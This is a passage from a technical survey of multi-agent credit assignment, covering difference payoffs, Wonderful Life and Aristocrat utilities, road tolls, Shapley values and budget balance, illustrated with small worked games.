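An agent can also affect others by failing to provide a benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) analyses a game in which each of n agents either earns a local reward w_L on its own or incurs a cost k to contribute to a team result that requires everyone. If all contribute, agent i receives nαᵢw_T, where αᵢ is its share of the credit. Full contribution is an equilibrium exactly when nαᵢw_T ≥ w_L + k for every agent.

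Suppose two agents have w_L = 4, k = 2 and w_T = 10. Full contribution is worth 16 in total, and both working alone is worth 8. With equal credit, each contributor receives 10 − 2 = 8, so neither wants to leave. If agent 1 gets three quarters of the credit, agent 2 receives 5 − 2 = 3 and prefers the 4 it can earn alone. Agent 2 gains 1 by leaving, and agent 1 loses 15. Full contribution has the same total value under both divisions of credit, so whether it is an equilibrium depends on the division. Both agents working alone is a strict equilibrium in either case, because a single contributor pays the cost and achieves nothing.

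### Game 2: a selfish equilibrium that is optimal

In Game 2, equal sharing gives a very different result:

| Game 2, equal shares | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 5, 5 | 10, 1 |
| Agent 1 at B | 9, 10 | 9, 1 |

Agent 2 always prefers A to C because it receives at least 5 at A and only 1 at C. With agent 2 at A, agent 1 receives 5 at A or 9 at B, so it goes to B. The only equilibrium is therefore (B, A), which is also the optimum, with a team value of 19. The equilibrium is strict because agent 1 would lose 4 by moving alone and agent 2 would lose 9. Neither agent needs to know or care about the team value.

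Agent 1's choice still affects agent 2. If agent 1 moved from B to A, agent 2 would lose 5, just as agent 1 does in Game 1 when its partner joins it. But agent 1 has no selfish reason to move, so this effect does no harm.

The same reasoning applies to every game of this kind. Suppose A is worth 10 and each agent has an alternative site of its own, worth less than 10. The team always does better if one agent leaves A, and does best if the agent with the better alternative leaves. But an agent that shares A gains by leaving only if its alternative is worth more than 5.

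| Alternatives worth more than 5 | Pure equilibria under equal sharing | Result for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both agents at A | Below the optimum |
| One | The agent with that alternative leaves | Optimum |
| Both | Either agent leaves and the other stays | Optimum or worse, depending on who leaves |

Game 2 is in the second row. If C were worth 6 instead of 1, the game would be in the third row. The optimum (B, A) would still be stable, but so would (A, C), worth only 16.

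### When agents choose quantities

General conditions are available for agents that choose quantities, and a small example shows what they require. Two hauliers each send one tonne of goods and can divide it between two roads. The cost per tonne on a road equals the total number of tonnes on it. If each haulier minimises its own cost, each sends half a tonne by each road, which also minimises their combined cost. If the second road also has a fixed charge of 1 per tonne, each haulier sends 2/3 of a tonne by the first road, although 5/8 would be best for the team. Their selfish choices raise the combined cost from 2.875 to 2.89, an increase of about half a percent.

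The hauliers meet the condition on slopes described earlier, from the structural analysis by Xu and colleagues, only without the charge. Besides convex costs, the theorem assumes smooth costs, a closed and bounded range of choices, and no randomness.

Xu and colleagues also show how far selfish agents in a common congestion model are from meeting the condition. Each vehicle's cost has a part that depends on its own flow, a shared part that depends on its flow multiplied by everyone else's, and a fixed charge. When a vehicle adds flow to a busy link, the shared part rises once in its own cost and again in the others' costs, but a selfish vehicle counts only the first increase. One correction is therefore to double the weight each vehicle gives the shared part and keep the other weights equal to the team's.

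The model was tested on a standard road network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with four vehicles and 64 combinations of weights. In some combinations, the selfish equilibrium was the team optimum. The gap in total travel time between the equilibrium and the optimum shrank as the vehicles gave more weight to the shared part of their payoffs.

The freight-routing paper by Xu and colleagues guarantees agreement between the equilibrium and the optimum only if each shipper's cost changes by the same amount as the team's whenever that shipper changes its plan. Such payoffs are not selfish in the sense used here. For shippers who minimise their own transport costs, the paper shows only that the equilibrium is within η/κ of the optimum. Here η measures how much the slopes of the shippers' own costs differ between the equilibrium and the optimum, and κ measures how quickly those slopes change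 with the plans. (The theorem is printed with κη, but its proof gives η/κ.) Selfish shippers therefore end up near the optimum when η is small, even if they do not reach it.

In one of the paper's simulations, partial cooperation led to a higher total cost than no cooperation. Four shippers shared a network, and shipper 2 paid less at the selfish equilibrium than at the team optimum. When shipper 2 alone switched to its equilibrium plan, the total cost rose. It fell somewhat when the others became selfish too. An assessor who compares only the optimum with the equilibrium would miss this worse case.

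The results for convex costs do not carry over to Games 1 and 2, and the version of Game 2 with C worth 6 shows why. At (A, C), neither agent can raise the team value by changing only its own action, yet the team value is 16 and the optimum is 19.

### How much self-interest an optimum can survive

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) measure how badly selfish payoffs fail by letting agents agree in advance to give each other part of their rewards. Their *general self-interest level* is the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep if the optimum is to be a dominant strategy for all, meaning that each agent's part in it is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. A level near 1 means that agents need only a small stake in each other's success.

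In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other.

- If the other agent cooperates, cooperating pays 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 and defecting pays 3s. Cooperation is at least as good if s ≤ 2/3.
- If the other agent defects, cooperating pays 3(1 − s) and defecting pays s + (1 − s) = 1. Cooperation is again at least as good if s ≤ 2/3.

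The self-interest level is therefore 2/3. Agents that keep exactly that share are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they must keep less for cooperation to be strictly better. If they keep 60%, for example, a cooperator receives 2 against a cooperator and 1.2 against a defector, while a defector receives 1.8 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

A defector raises its own reward by d = 1 and lowers the other player's by c = 2. After the transfers, it keeps a share s of the gain and bears a share 1 − s of the loss, so it does not benefit from defecting if sd ≤ (1 − s)c, or s ≤ c/(c + d). Willis and colleagues use payoffs with c = 3 and d = 1, which give a threshold of 3/4.

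With more agents, the level depends on who benefits from whose cooperation. Willis and colleagues compare two three-agent games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives others 3 in total. In the first, the 3 is divided equally between the other two agents, and the level falls to 3/5. With n agents it is 3/(3 + (n − 1)), so ten agents could keep only a quarter of their rewards. In the second, each agent's cooperation benefits just one other agent, in a circle, and the level stays at 3/4 for any number of agents. Each agent then gives a quarter of its reward to the one whose cooperation it depends on. If the agents in the circle had to divide their transfers equally among the others, three of them could again keep only 3/5.

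The method requires a currency that all agents value equally and a way to make the agreement binding. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of conditions to check roughly doubles with each added agent. The program by Willis and colleagues took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over time.

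Game 1 has no self-interest level because the best site for one agent depends on where the other goes, so no division of the rewards makes an optimum dominant. Transfers can still make an optimum an equilibrium. If agent 2 leaves B, its own reward rises by 1 and agent 1's falls by 5, so (A, B) is an equilibrium if each agent keeps at most 5/6 of its reward. Below that share, (A, A) is no longer an equilibrium, and the only pure equilibria are the two optima. The agents then have to settle which of them goes to B.

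## Building a counterfactual payoff that makes the optimum stable

In Game 1 under equal sharing, agent 2 leaves site B for a share of A that comes entirely out of agent 1's payoff. The difference payoff does not reward such a move, because it gives an agent only what the team would have lost had the agent taken its baseline action instead. This makes every optimum stable, whatever the shape of W.

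### The proof

Let Dᵢ be agent i's difference payoff with baseline action bᵢ. Keep the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed and compare two actions for agent i, aᵢ and aᵢ′.

1. At the first action, Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).
2. At the second, Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The subtracted term is the same as in line 1, because it contains only the baseline action and the others' actions, and neither has changed.
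3. Subtracting line 1 from line 2 cancels that term: Dᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − W(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).
4. Line 3 holds for every agent, every pair of its actions and every combination of the others' actions. W is therefore an exact potential of the game.
5. At an optimum, no change of action raises W. By line 3, no agent can then raise its own payoff by changing its action alone, so the optimum is a Nash equilibrium.

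Only line 2 uses the baseline, and it holds for any subtracted term that doesn't change with agent i's action. The agents may also differ in their actions and abilities.

Difference payoffs are only one family of aligned payoffs. Wolpert and Tumer describe all of them in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. In a game played once, an agent's payoff is aligned exactly when it can be written as a function of W and the other agents' actions that increases with W. For example, three times W is aligned, and so is the cube of W minus any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions.

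### Game 1 under difference payoffs

With absence as the baseline, the payoffs in Game 1 are as follows, with agent 1's first:

| Game 1, difference payoffs | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| Agent 1 at B | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

At (A, A), either agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by moving to B, which also raises the team value by 4. At (B, B), either can gain 10 by moving to A. At (A, B), agent 1 would lose 10 by moving and agent 2 would lose 4. The only pure equilibria are therefore the two optima, (A, B) and (B, A), and both are strict. The price of anarchy rises from 0.71 under equal sharing to 1.

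At (A, B), agent 2 is no better off than under equal sharing. It stays at B because moving to A would now give it nothing instead of 5.

### The same equilibria as the team payoff

The team payoff makes the optimum stable even without the subtracted term. By line 3 of the proof, the team and counterfactual payoffs have the same pure equilibria, including a suboptimal one in Game 2. They also have the same mixed equilibria, because the subtracted term's expected value doesn't depend on the agent's own choice.

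*When Smoothness is Not Enough* uses this equivalence as a shortcut to find the price of anarchy of the team payoff. It calculates the price of anarchy of the difference payoff instead, because the two must be equal.

The subtraction also does not fix a selfish payoff. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) notes that, for any payoff, subtracting what the agent would receive if it were absent leaves every best response unchanged. Under equal sharing, an absent agent receives nothing, so in Game 1 the subtracted term would be zero and (A, A) would remain the only equilibrium. Replacing the selfish payoff with W before subtracting makes the optimum stable.

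The choice between selfish and difference payoffs therefore determines which joint actions are stable, while the choice between team and difference payoffs affects only how clearly an agent sees the effect of its own action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* makes the same distinction. Team and difference payoffs are equally aligned, so Wolpert and Tumer choose between them by how easily an agent can learn from each.

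Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, give an example with two agents on a strip of six squares, which holds one token worth 10 and another worth 5. Each agent makes two moves and collects any token it reaches first. With selfish payoffs, agent 2 takes the 10, and agent 1 reaches the same square one step later, when the token is gone. The team collects 10. If agent 2 went the other way, it would collect the 5, agent 1 would collect the 10, and the team would have 15, but agent 2 could then gain 5 for itself by going back to the 10.

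With agent 2's absence as the baseline, the difference payoff for taking the larger token is 10 on the first step and −10 on the second, because the other agent would have collected that token on the second step if agent 2 were absent. The total is 0, so agent 2 prefers the smaller token, which gives it 5, and the optimum is stable.

### Choosing the baseline

Every fixed baseline gives the same equilibria, so a designer can choose one based on its signal and the information it requires. There are four main choices.

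With **absence** as the counterfactual, agent i's payoff is W(a) − W(∅ᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where ∅ᵢ means that the agent takes no part. This is the original Wonderful Life Utility.

With a **fixed default**, the payoff is W(a) − W(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where cᵢ is some standard action, such as site B in Game 1. Wolpert and Tumer use the name Wonderful Life Utility for this version too, and call cᵢ the "clamping parameter".

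With an **average action** as the counterfactual, the payoff is W(a) − W(āᵢ, a₋ᵢ), where āᵢ divides agent i among its actions. In Game 1, āᵢ could put half the agent at A and half at B. No agent can take this action, so the designer has to extend W to fractions of agents. Tumer and Agogino do this by counting a token's value in proportion to the number of agents on its square, including fractions, up to one agent.

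**The expected value over the agent's own actions.** The payoff is

uᵢ(a) = W(a) − Σ pᵢ(aᵢ′) W(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all of agent i's actions and pᵢ(aᵢ′) is the probability that it chooses aᵢ′. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this the Aristocrat Utility. It compares the action an agent took with what the agent achieves on average, given what everyone else did.

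A payoff that replaces an agent's action with its average action often approximates the Aristocrat Utility well, but the two payoffs are equal only if W at the average action equals the average of W. Suppose two agents each choose one of two roads, and the team's cost is the sum of the squared numbers of agents on the roads. If agent 2 is on the first road, the cost is 4 if agent 1 joins it and 2 if agent 1 takes the other, so the average cost is 3. Agent 1's average action puts half an agent on each road, which gives a cost of 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The two payoffs differ by 0.5 whichever road agent 1 takes, so the better road is the same under both.

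The next table gives agent 1's payoff in Game 1 under each design. For the average action and the Aristocrat Utility, agent 1 is equally likely to choose either site, and the two designs happen to give the same payoffs. The last column measures noise as "opacity", which Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, describe as a payoff's variance over the other agents' actions while the agent's own action stays fixed. Here agent 2 also chooses each site with probability one half, and the column averages the variance over agent 1's two actions.

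| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 at A: choosing A, choosing B | Agent 2 at B: choosing A, choosing B | Variance due to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (equal share) | 5, 4 | 10, 2 | 3.6 |
| Team | 10, 14 | 14, 4 | 14.5 |
| Difference, absence | 0, 4 | 10, 0 | 14.5 |
| Difference, default B | −4, 0 | 10, 0 | 24.5 |
| Difference, average action | −2, 2 | 5, −5 | 12.25 |
| Aristocrat | −2, 2 | 5, −5 | 12.25 |

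In every row except the first, agent 1 gains 4 by choosing B when agent 2 is at A, and gains 10 by choosing A when agent 2 is at B. The selfish payoff has the least noise, but it favors the wrong site when agent 2 is at A.

In a game this small, subtracting a baseline doesn't necessarily give agents a clearer signal. A baseline that removes the agent does no better than the team payoff, and one that replaces its action with B does worse. Subtracting a baseline helps more when there are many agents. Suppose 50 more agents work at sites of their own, and each collects 10 half of the time. They add 1,250 to the variance of agent 1's team payoff but nothing to the variance of its difference payoff, because their contributions appear in both terms and cancel. How much this helps agents that learn by trial and error has to be measured in experiments. In those run so far, a baseline that uses an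 average action has usually done better than one that removes the agent.

### The Aristocrat Utility and its own probabilities

The Aristocrat Utility has the lowest variance in the table among payoffs of the form W minus a function of the others' actions, because it subtracts the average of W over agent i's own actions for each choice the others might make. The others' choices can then still change which action is better for the agent, but its average payoff over its own actions is always zero. Wolpert and Tumer derive the formula by minimising a related measure of noise, using some approximations.

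However, the formula contains the agent's own probabilities, which change once the agent starts to pursue the payoff. Suppose agent 2 stays at A and agent 1 starts by choosing each site half of the time. The subtracted term is 12, so agent 1 receives −2 at A and 2 at B. Once it learns to choose B nine times out of ten, the average of W becomes 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6, and the correct payoffs become −3.6 and 0.4. The payoff it learned from is no longer its Aristocrat Utility. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem.

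In this example B stays better by 4 after each recalculation, so an agent that compares single actions still makes the right choice. The problem is more serious if the agent chooses its probabilities and the formula updates immediately. Its expected payoff is then the average of W minus the same average, which is zero whatever probabilities it chooses. No agent would have a reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another, so every combination would be an equilibrium.

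One solution is to fix the probabilities in the formula beforehand. Tumer and Agogino treat an agent's four possible moves as equally likely, whatever the agent has learned. The subtracted term then doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so the proof applies, although the payoff's noise advantage shrinks as the real probabilities move away from one quarter. Another is to use a Wonderful Life payoff with an average action as the baseline, which Wolpert and Tumer often find easier in practice.

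Learning algorithms can also recalculate the average regularly but treat it as a constant during each update. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a 2018 training method, does this with a "critic", a model trained to predict the team's return. Each agent receives the critic's prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction over all its actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that COMA leaves the reward itself unchanged and alters only the estimate of how each agent should adjust its behaviour.

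Suppose agent 1 chooses A with probability p while the subtracted term stays at 12. Its expected payoff is 10p + 14(1 − p) − 12, which falls by 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, just as the expected team value does, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the slope. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves in general that, when training with sampled actions, subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged. A shared team reward is the case where that term is zero.

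### Pigou's two roads and the toll

Road tolls apply the same idea to agents who already have preferences. The standard example is Pigou's network, here with the numbers Garrido-Merchán uses. One unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers, splits between two roads. The upper road always takes 1 unit of time. The lower road takes x units of time, where x is the share of traffic that uses it.

If any drivers are on the upper road, the lower one is faster, so selfish drivers all move to the lower road. Then x = 1 and every journey takes 1. The average journey time for all traffic is

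x · x + (1 − x) · 1.

Its slope is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2. At this optimum, half the traffic takes each road, and the average is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Garrido-Merchán reports the price of anarchy as the ratio of costs, 1/0.75 = 4/3.

A toll of x on the lower road, in the same units as time, raises each driver's time plus toll there from x to x + x = 2x. Drivers switch roads until this total is the same on both, at 2x = 1, so half of them move to the upper road and the average journey time falls to 0.75.

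The toll equals the delay a driver causes to others. Traffic of size x on the lower road spends a total time of x². If a small amount ε joins it, the total becomes (x + ε)², an increase of about 2xε. Half of this increase, xε, is the new drivers' own travel time, and the other half is the delay to the drivers already there, each of whom now takes ε longer. A selfish driver already considers the first part, and the toll adds the second. Travel time plus toll is therefore the driver's effect on the total, which is the difference payoff with its sign reversed and absence as the baseline.

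The same calculation works for a small number of drivers. Suppose there are ten and the lower road takes n/10 when n of them use it:

| Drivers on the lower road | Last driver's own time | Delay to the others, in total | Sum | Total time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |

A driver who considers only their own travel time (the second column) has no reason to leave the lower road, even when all ten drivers are on it. A driver who also counts the delay they cause the others takes the lower road as long as their own time plus that delay is below 1, the time on the upper road. The fifth driver takes the lower road and the sixth does not, which gives the lowest total travel time.

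In the version with very many drivers, a constant toll of 1/2 would have the same result, because x + 1/2 = 1 also gives x = 1/2. But the designer would have to calculate the optimum before setting that toll, while a toll that follows the traffic requires only the current delay.

With the toll, drivers on the lower road spend 1/2 in time and 1/2 in money, and the others spend 1 in time, so each driver's total is still 1. The saving of 0.25 equals the toll revenue, since half the drivers pay 1/2 each. Drivers benefit only if they get that money back, and the refund must not depend on which road a driver chooses, or it would change the choice again.

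Tumer and Agogino note that the Wonderful Life Utility resembles tolls of this kind and the payments in Groves. Their construction is more general because the baseline can be any action, whereas a toll for the harm an agent causes compares the agent's presence only with its absence.

### Where the construction breaks

The proof fails if the subtracted term changes with the agent's own action. This can happen through a small slip in the definition. Suppose a designer wants to measure an agent's contribution in Game 1 and asks what the team would lose if the agent's *site* closed, instead of what it would lose without the *agent*. With agent 2 at A, agent 1's two actions compare as follows:

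| Agent 1's action | W | W with agent 1's site closed | Resulting payoff | W without agent 1 | Difference payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The value without agent 1 is 10 in both rows, so it cancels. The value with the site closed depends on which site agent 1 chose. Moving from A to B would raise the team value by 4 but lower agent 1's payoff by 6. The mistaken payoff makes (A, A) the only pure equilibrium, the same bad result as equal sharing.

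*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a less obvious case. Ground crews and aircraft fight a simulated fire, and an aircraft cannot drop water within one cell of a ground unit. To calculate an agent's credit, the simulator replays one step without the water or fireline that the agent applied, but keeps the agent's position and everyone else's accepted actions the same. If a crew blocks a drop by standing too close, the drop is therefore missing from both the original step and the replay, and the crew's credit for that step doesn't reflect the loss.

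The same problem arises when later agents react to earlier ones. Suppose agent 1 moves first in Game 1, agent 2 sees the choice and goes to the other site, and agent 1 going to A reduces the team value by 3. If agent 1 chooses A, the team value is 14 − 3 = 11. Without agent 1, and with agent 2 still at B, it would be 4, so agent 1's payoff is 7. If agent 1 chooses B, the team value is 14. Without agent 1, and with agent 2 still at A, it would be 10, so agent 1's payoff is 4. Agent 1 therefore prefers A, although the team does better if it chooses B. The subtracted term, which is the team value without agent 1, differs between the two cases because agent 2's position depends on agent 1's choice.

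Wolpert and Tumer deal with this in the routing paper by resetting more than the agent's own action. They define an agent's *effect set* as everything that a change in its action would affect, and they replace all of it with fixed values in the subtracted term, so that the term is again independent of the agent's action. In the example, agent 2's reaction belongs to agent 1's effect set, so the subtracted term would leave out both agents and equal 0. Agent 1 would then receive 11 for A and 14 for B.

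Real effect sets are hard to determine. If the designer leaves out something the agent affects, the payoff is no longer exactly aligned, whereas including something the agent doesn't affect usually keeps the payoff aligned but makes it noisier. The routing experiments used a rough estimate that included all traffic to the same destination in the same period and ignored how one router's decisions affect what the others learn.

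Deshmukh and colleagues propose a different solution for teams that act in a fixed order, such as a chain of language models working on one answer. Each agent's baseline is the expected team value given only the actions taken before its own, averaged over its possible actions and later agents' reactions to each. The agent's credit then includes both its direct effect on the result and its indirect effect through later agents.

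Aligning payoffs with W also helps little if W omits part of what the designer wants. Suppose each visit to site B causes damage worth 6 that W doesn't count. W is still 14 for (A, B), but the real value is 8, less than the 10 from (A, A). The difference payoff still moves an agent to B, and a stronger incentive or a better learning algorithm would only move it there faster.

The routing paper gives an example in which routers ignore their effect on future traffic. Every router chooses the path that minimises the total cost of all traffic now in the network, which takes full account of the delays it causes to other current traffic. But the cost of passing through a router also depends on its recent load, so current choices raise the cost of later traffic. Wolpert and Tumer show that even perfect minimisation of the current cost can lead to a higher average cost over time.

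### What each baseline requires an agent to know

The parts of W that an agent cannot affect cancel out of a difference payoff, so the agent can often calculate its payoff without knowing all of W. How much information it needs depends on the baseline. Wolpert and Tumer compare the baselines in a version of the bar problem with seven nights, where the value of a night depends only on its attendance. The table assumes an agent that attends one night a week. The entry for the Aristocrat Utility follows from its formula.

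| Payoff | Attendance figures needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Team | All seven nights | None |
| Difference, absence | The agent's own night | None |
| Difference, default of attending every night | The other six nights | None |
| Difference, average action | All seven nights | A value for fractions of an agent |
| Aristocrat | All seven nights | The agent's own probabilities |

If the baseline is absence, the six nights the agent doesn't attend are the same in both terms of the payoff and cancel. If the baseline is attending every night, only the night the agent chose cancels. If the baseline is an average action, no night cancels, because the agent's attendance is spread over the whole week.

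In every case the agent must also know how attendance determines a night's value. Without that formula, someone has to measure the counterfactual. With ten agents and five actions each, simulating each agent's absence takes one extra run per agent, or 11 runs including the actual one. The Aristocrat Utility takes four extra runs per agent, or 41 in total. Sequences of actions would require far more. Tumer and Agogino note that an agent choosing among four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ possible sequences, more than a million, so they average only over the latest move.

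These requirements cover calculating a payoff after the agents have acted. To choose the best action in advance, an agent also has to predict what the others will do. If agent 1 in Game 1 believes that agent 2 is at B when agent 2 is at A, agent 1 expects 10 from A and 0 from B. It goes to A, and the team collects 10 instead of 14. The payoff is still aligned, and the loss comes from agent 1's wrong prediction.

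An error only in the subtracted term doesn't change how the agent's actions rank if it is the same for all of them. With agent 2 at A, an error of 3 might turn agent 1's payoffs of 0 and 4 into −3 and 1, and B would still be better by 4. Errors that vary between actions can reverse the ranking. They are likely when an agent has to learn the counterfactual from experience, because it sees only the result of the action it took.

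Moghaddasi tests how large such errors are. In the wildfire simulator, each of eight agents has 20 possible actions, and the program can return to any moment and replay it with a different action but the same random events. Moghaddasi uses these replays to measure each action's effect directly, then compares the results with the credit assigned by four trained critics like those in COMA. The critics' predictions account for about 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they give to individual actions is 9 to 42 times larger than the measured effects.

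Credit that is uniformly too large would still rank the actions correctly. But the critics rank the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these agents have very different abilities. The rankings were already this similar before training. It is unknown whether the ranking is right for any one agent, because the measured effects were too noisy to rank even with 256 replays of each action.

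## Dividing the credit when payoffs must add up or agents have their own preferences

Difference payoffs make every optimum stable, but they don't always add up to the team value. In Game 1 they add up to the team value of 14 at (A, B), but to 0 at (A, A), where the team value is 10. If the payoffs are wages or shares of a prize, the total has to match the money available. A payoff rule is *budget-balanced* if its payoffs add up to the team value at every joint action.

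The total can also be too high, as in an example from Garrido-Merchán with three agents:

| Agents taking part | Team value |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 4 |
| 3 alone | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 11 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 8 |
| All three | 14 |

With absence as the baseline, the difference payoffs are 14 − 8 = 6 for agent 1, 6 for agent 2 and 14 − 11 = 3 for agent 3. They add up to 15, which is 1 more than the team's payoff of 14.

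### The Shapley value

The standard way to divide exactly 14 is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and credit each with the rise in team value when it joins. In any one order the credits add up to 14, because together they take the team value from 0 to 14. But an agent's credit depends on when it joins, so the Shapley value averages over all the orders:

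| Order of joining | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Average | 5.667 | 5.667 | 2.667 |

Written as a formula, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every group C that doesn't include agent i, |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the team value if only the agents in C take part. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in C join before agent i.

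The difference payoff is the term in this average where C contains all the other agents, and it has weight 1/n. In the table, it is the 6 in the two orders where agent 1 joins last. The Shapley value averages that 6 with what agent 1 would add to smaller teams, so it equals the difference payoff if an agent adds the same amount to every team.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule under which the credits add up to the team value, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that never changes the team value gets nothing, and the credit for two tasks together is the sum of the credits for each. The rule takes far more computation than the difference payoff. For 20 agents, it needs the team value of 1,048,576 groups (counting the empty one), compared with 21 for all the difference payoffs. Programs therefore usually estimate the credits from a random sample of orders.

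*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) uses another description of the Shapley value, which shows where the extra 1 comes from. It splits the team value into amounts that each appear only when a particular group is complete. In the example, the agents add 4, 4 and 1 on their own, and each of the three pairs adds another 3. These amounts sum to 18, but the team value is 14, so the full team of three must add −4. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the members of its group, while the difference payoff gives every member the whole amount. Difference payoffs count the pairs' total of 9 twice and the −4 three times, so they sum to 14 + 9 − 8 = 15.

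### What adding up costs

Equal sharing in the covering games is also the Shapley value. Of k agents at a site, the first to arrive adds the site's whole value and the rest add nothing, and each agent is first in 1/k of the possible orders. So under the Shapley value, both agents in Game 1 also choose site A. If agent 2 joins agent 1 there, its Shapley value is 5, the average of the 10 it would add if agent 1 were absent and the 0 it adds when agent 1 is present. This is more than the 4 it would get at B.

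An unequal split can work in a particular game. If agent 1 receives 7 of a shared site A and agent 2 receives 3, agent 2 stays at B in Game 1 and (A, B) becomes the only equilibrium. The same split keeps the optimum of Game 2 stable. But no split works in every game. However the rule divides a shared site A, one of the two agents receives at least 5. If that agent has an alternative worth 4 and the other has one worth 1, the team does best, with 14, when that agent leaves A to the other. But that agent can then gain at least 1 by moving to A, so the optimum is not an equilibrium.

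The loss can be larger with more agents. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a team value with diminishing returns where, for any choice of weights, there is a game whose best equilibrium is worth half the optimum.

Their own theorem shows that a designer who wants budget balance has few other rules to choose from. It makes these assumptions:

- Each agent chooses one or more resources, such as sites or network links.
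- The team value is a sum over resources, and each resource's value depends only on which agents use it.
- The rule gives each user of a resource a payoff that depends only on who the users are, and it treats resources with the same value function alike.
- A pure equilibrium must exist in every game that uses these value functions, whatever the number of resources and whichever of them each agent can choose.

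A budget-balanced rule meets these conditions only if it is a *generalised weighted Shapley value*. A weighted Shapley value divides each group's amount in proportion to fixed weights, such as 7 to 3, instead of equally. The generalised version also sorts the agents into ranked classes, and only the group's members in its highest class share the group's amount.

Without budget balance, the rule must still be a generalised weighted Shapley value, but one calculated from the total it distributes instead of the team value. Difference payoffs fit this description, so they are excluded only when payoffs must add up to the team value. At site A in Game 1, difference payoffs total 10 for a lone agent and 0 for two agents. In the Shapley calculation for those totals, the first agent to arrive adds 10 and the second removes 10. Averaged over both orders of arrival, each agent contributes 0, which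 is its difference payoff.

For every rule outside the family, the proof constructs a game with no pure equilibrium. Equal sharing can fall outside the family when the agents are not interchangeable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent produces 3 alone, and the total is still 3 when a second agent joins. Equal sharing gives the second agent 1.5 anyway, which is enough for some game to have no pure equilibrium.

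All the rules that pass give the game a potential, usually a weighted one, so a designer who needs the guarantee gains nothing by looking beyond potential games. But the guarantee covers a very wide range of games, and many designers don't need one that broad. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that another rule works for covering games in which each agent chooses only one site, as in Games 1 and 2. The argument about a shared site A still applies to this rule, because it applies to any division of a site's value.

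### When only the total output is visible

In the covering games, anyone can see which site an agent chose. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considers teams in which members can hide how hard they work. Suppose two workers exert efforts e₁ and e₂ and together produce e₁ + e₂. Worker i's effort costs that worker eᵢ²/2, and the team value is the surplus, which is output minus both effort costs.

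One more unit of effort produces 1 and costs e, so the surplus is highest when both workers exert effort 1. Output is then 2, the effort costs are 1/2 each, and the surplus is 1. But if the workers share the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces and stops at effort 1/2. Output falls to 1, the effort costs fall to 1/8 each, and the surplus falls to 0.75. Other fixed shares produce a smaller surplus. With a 70/30 split, for example, the efforts are 0.7 and 0.3 and the surplus is 0.71.

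A worker chooses effort 1 only if it receives all of the last unit of output. For both workers to choose effort 1, each must therefore receive an extra 1 when output rises by 1, which budget balance makes impossible.

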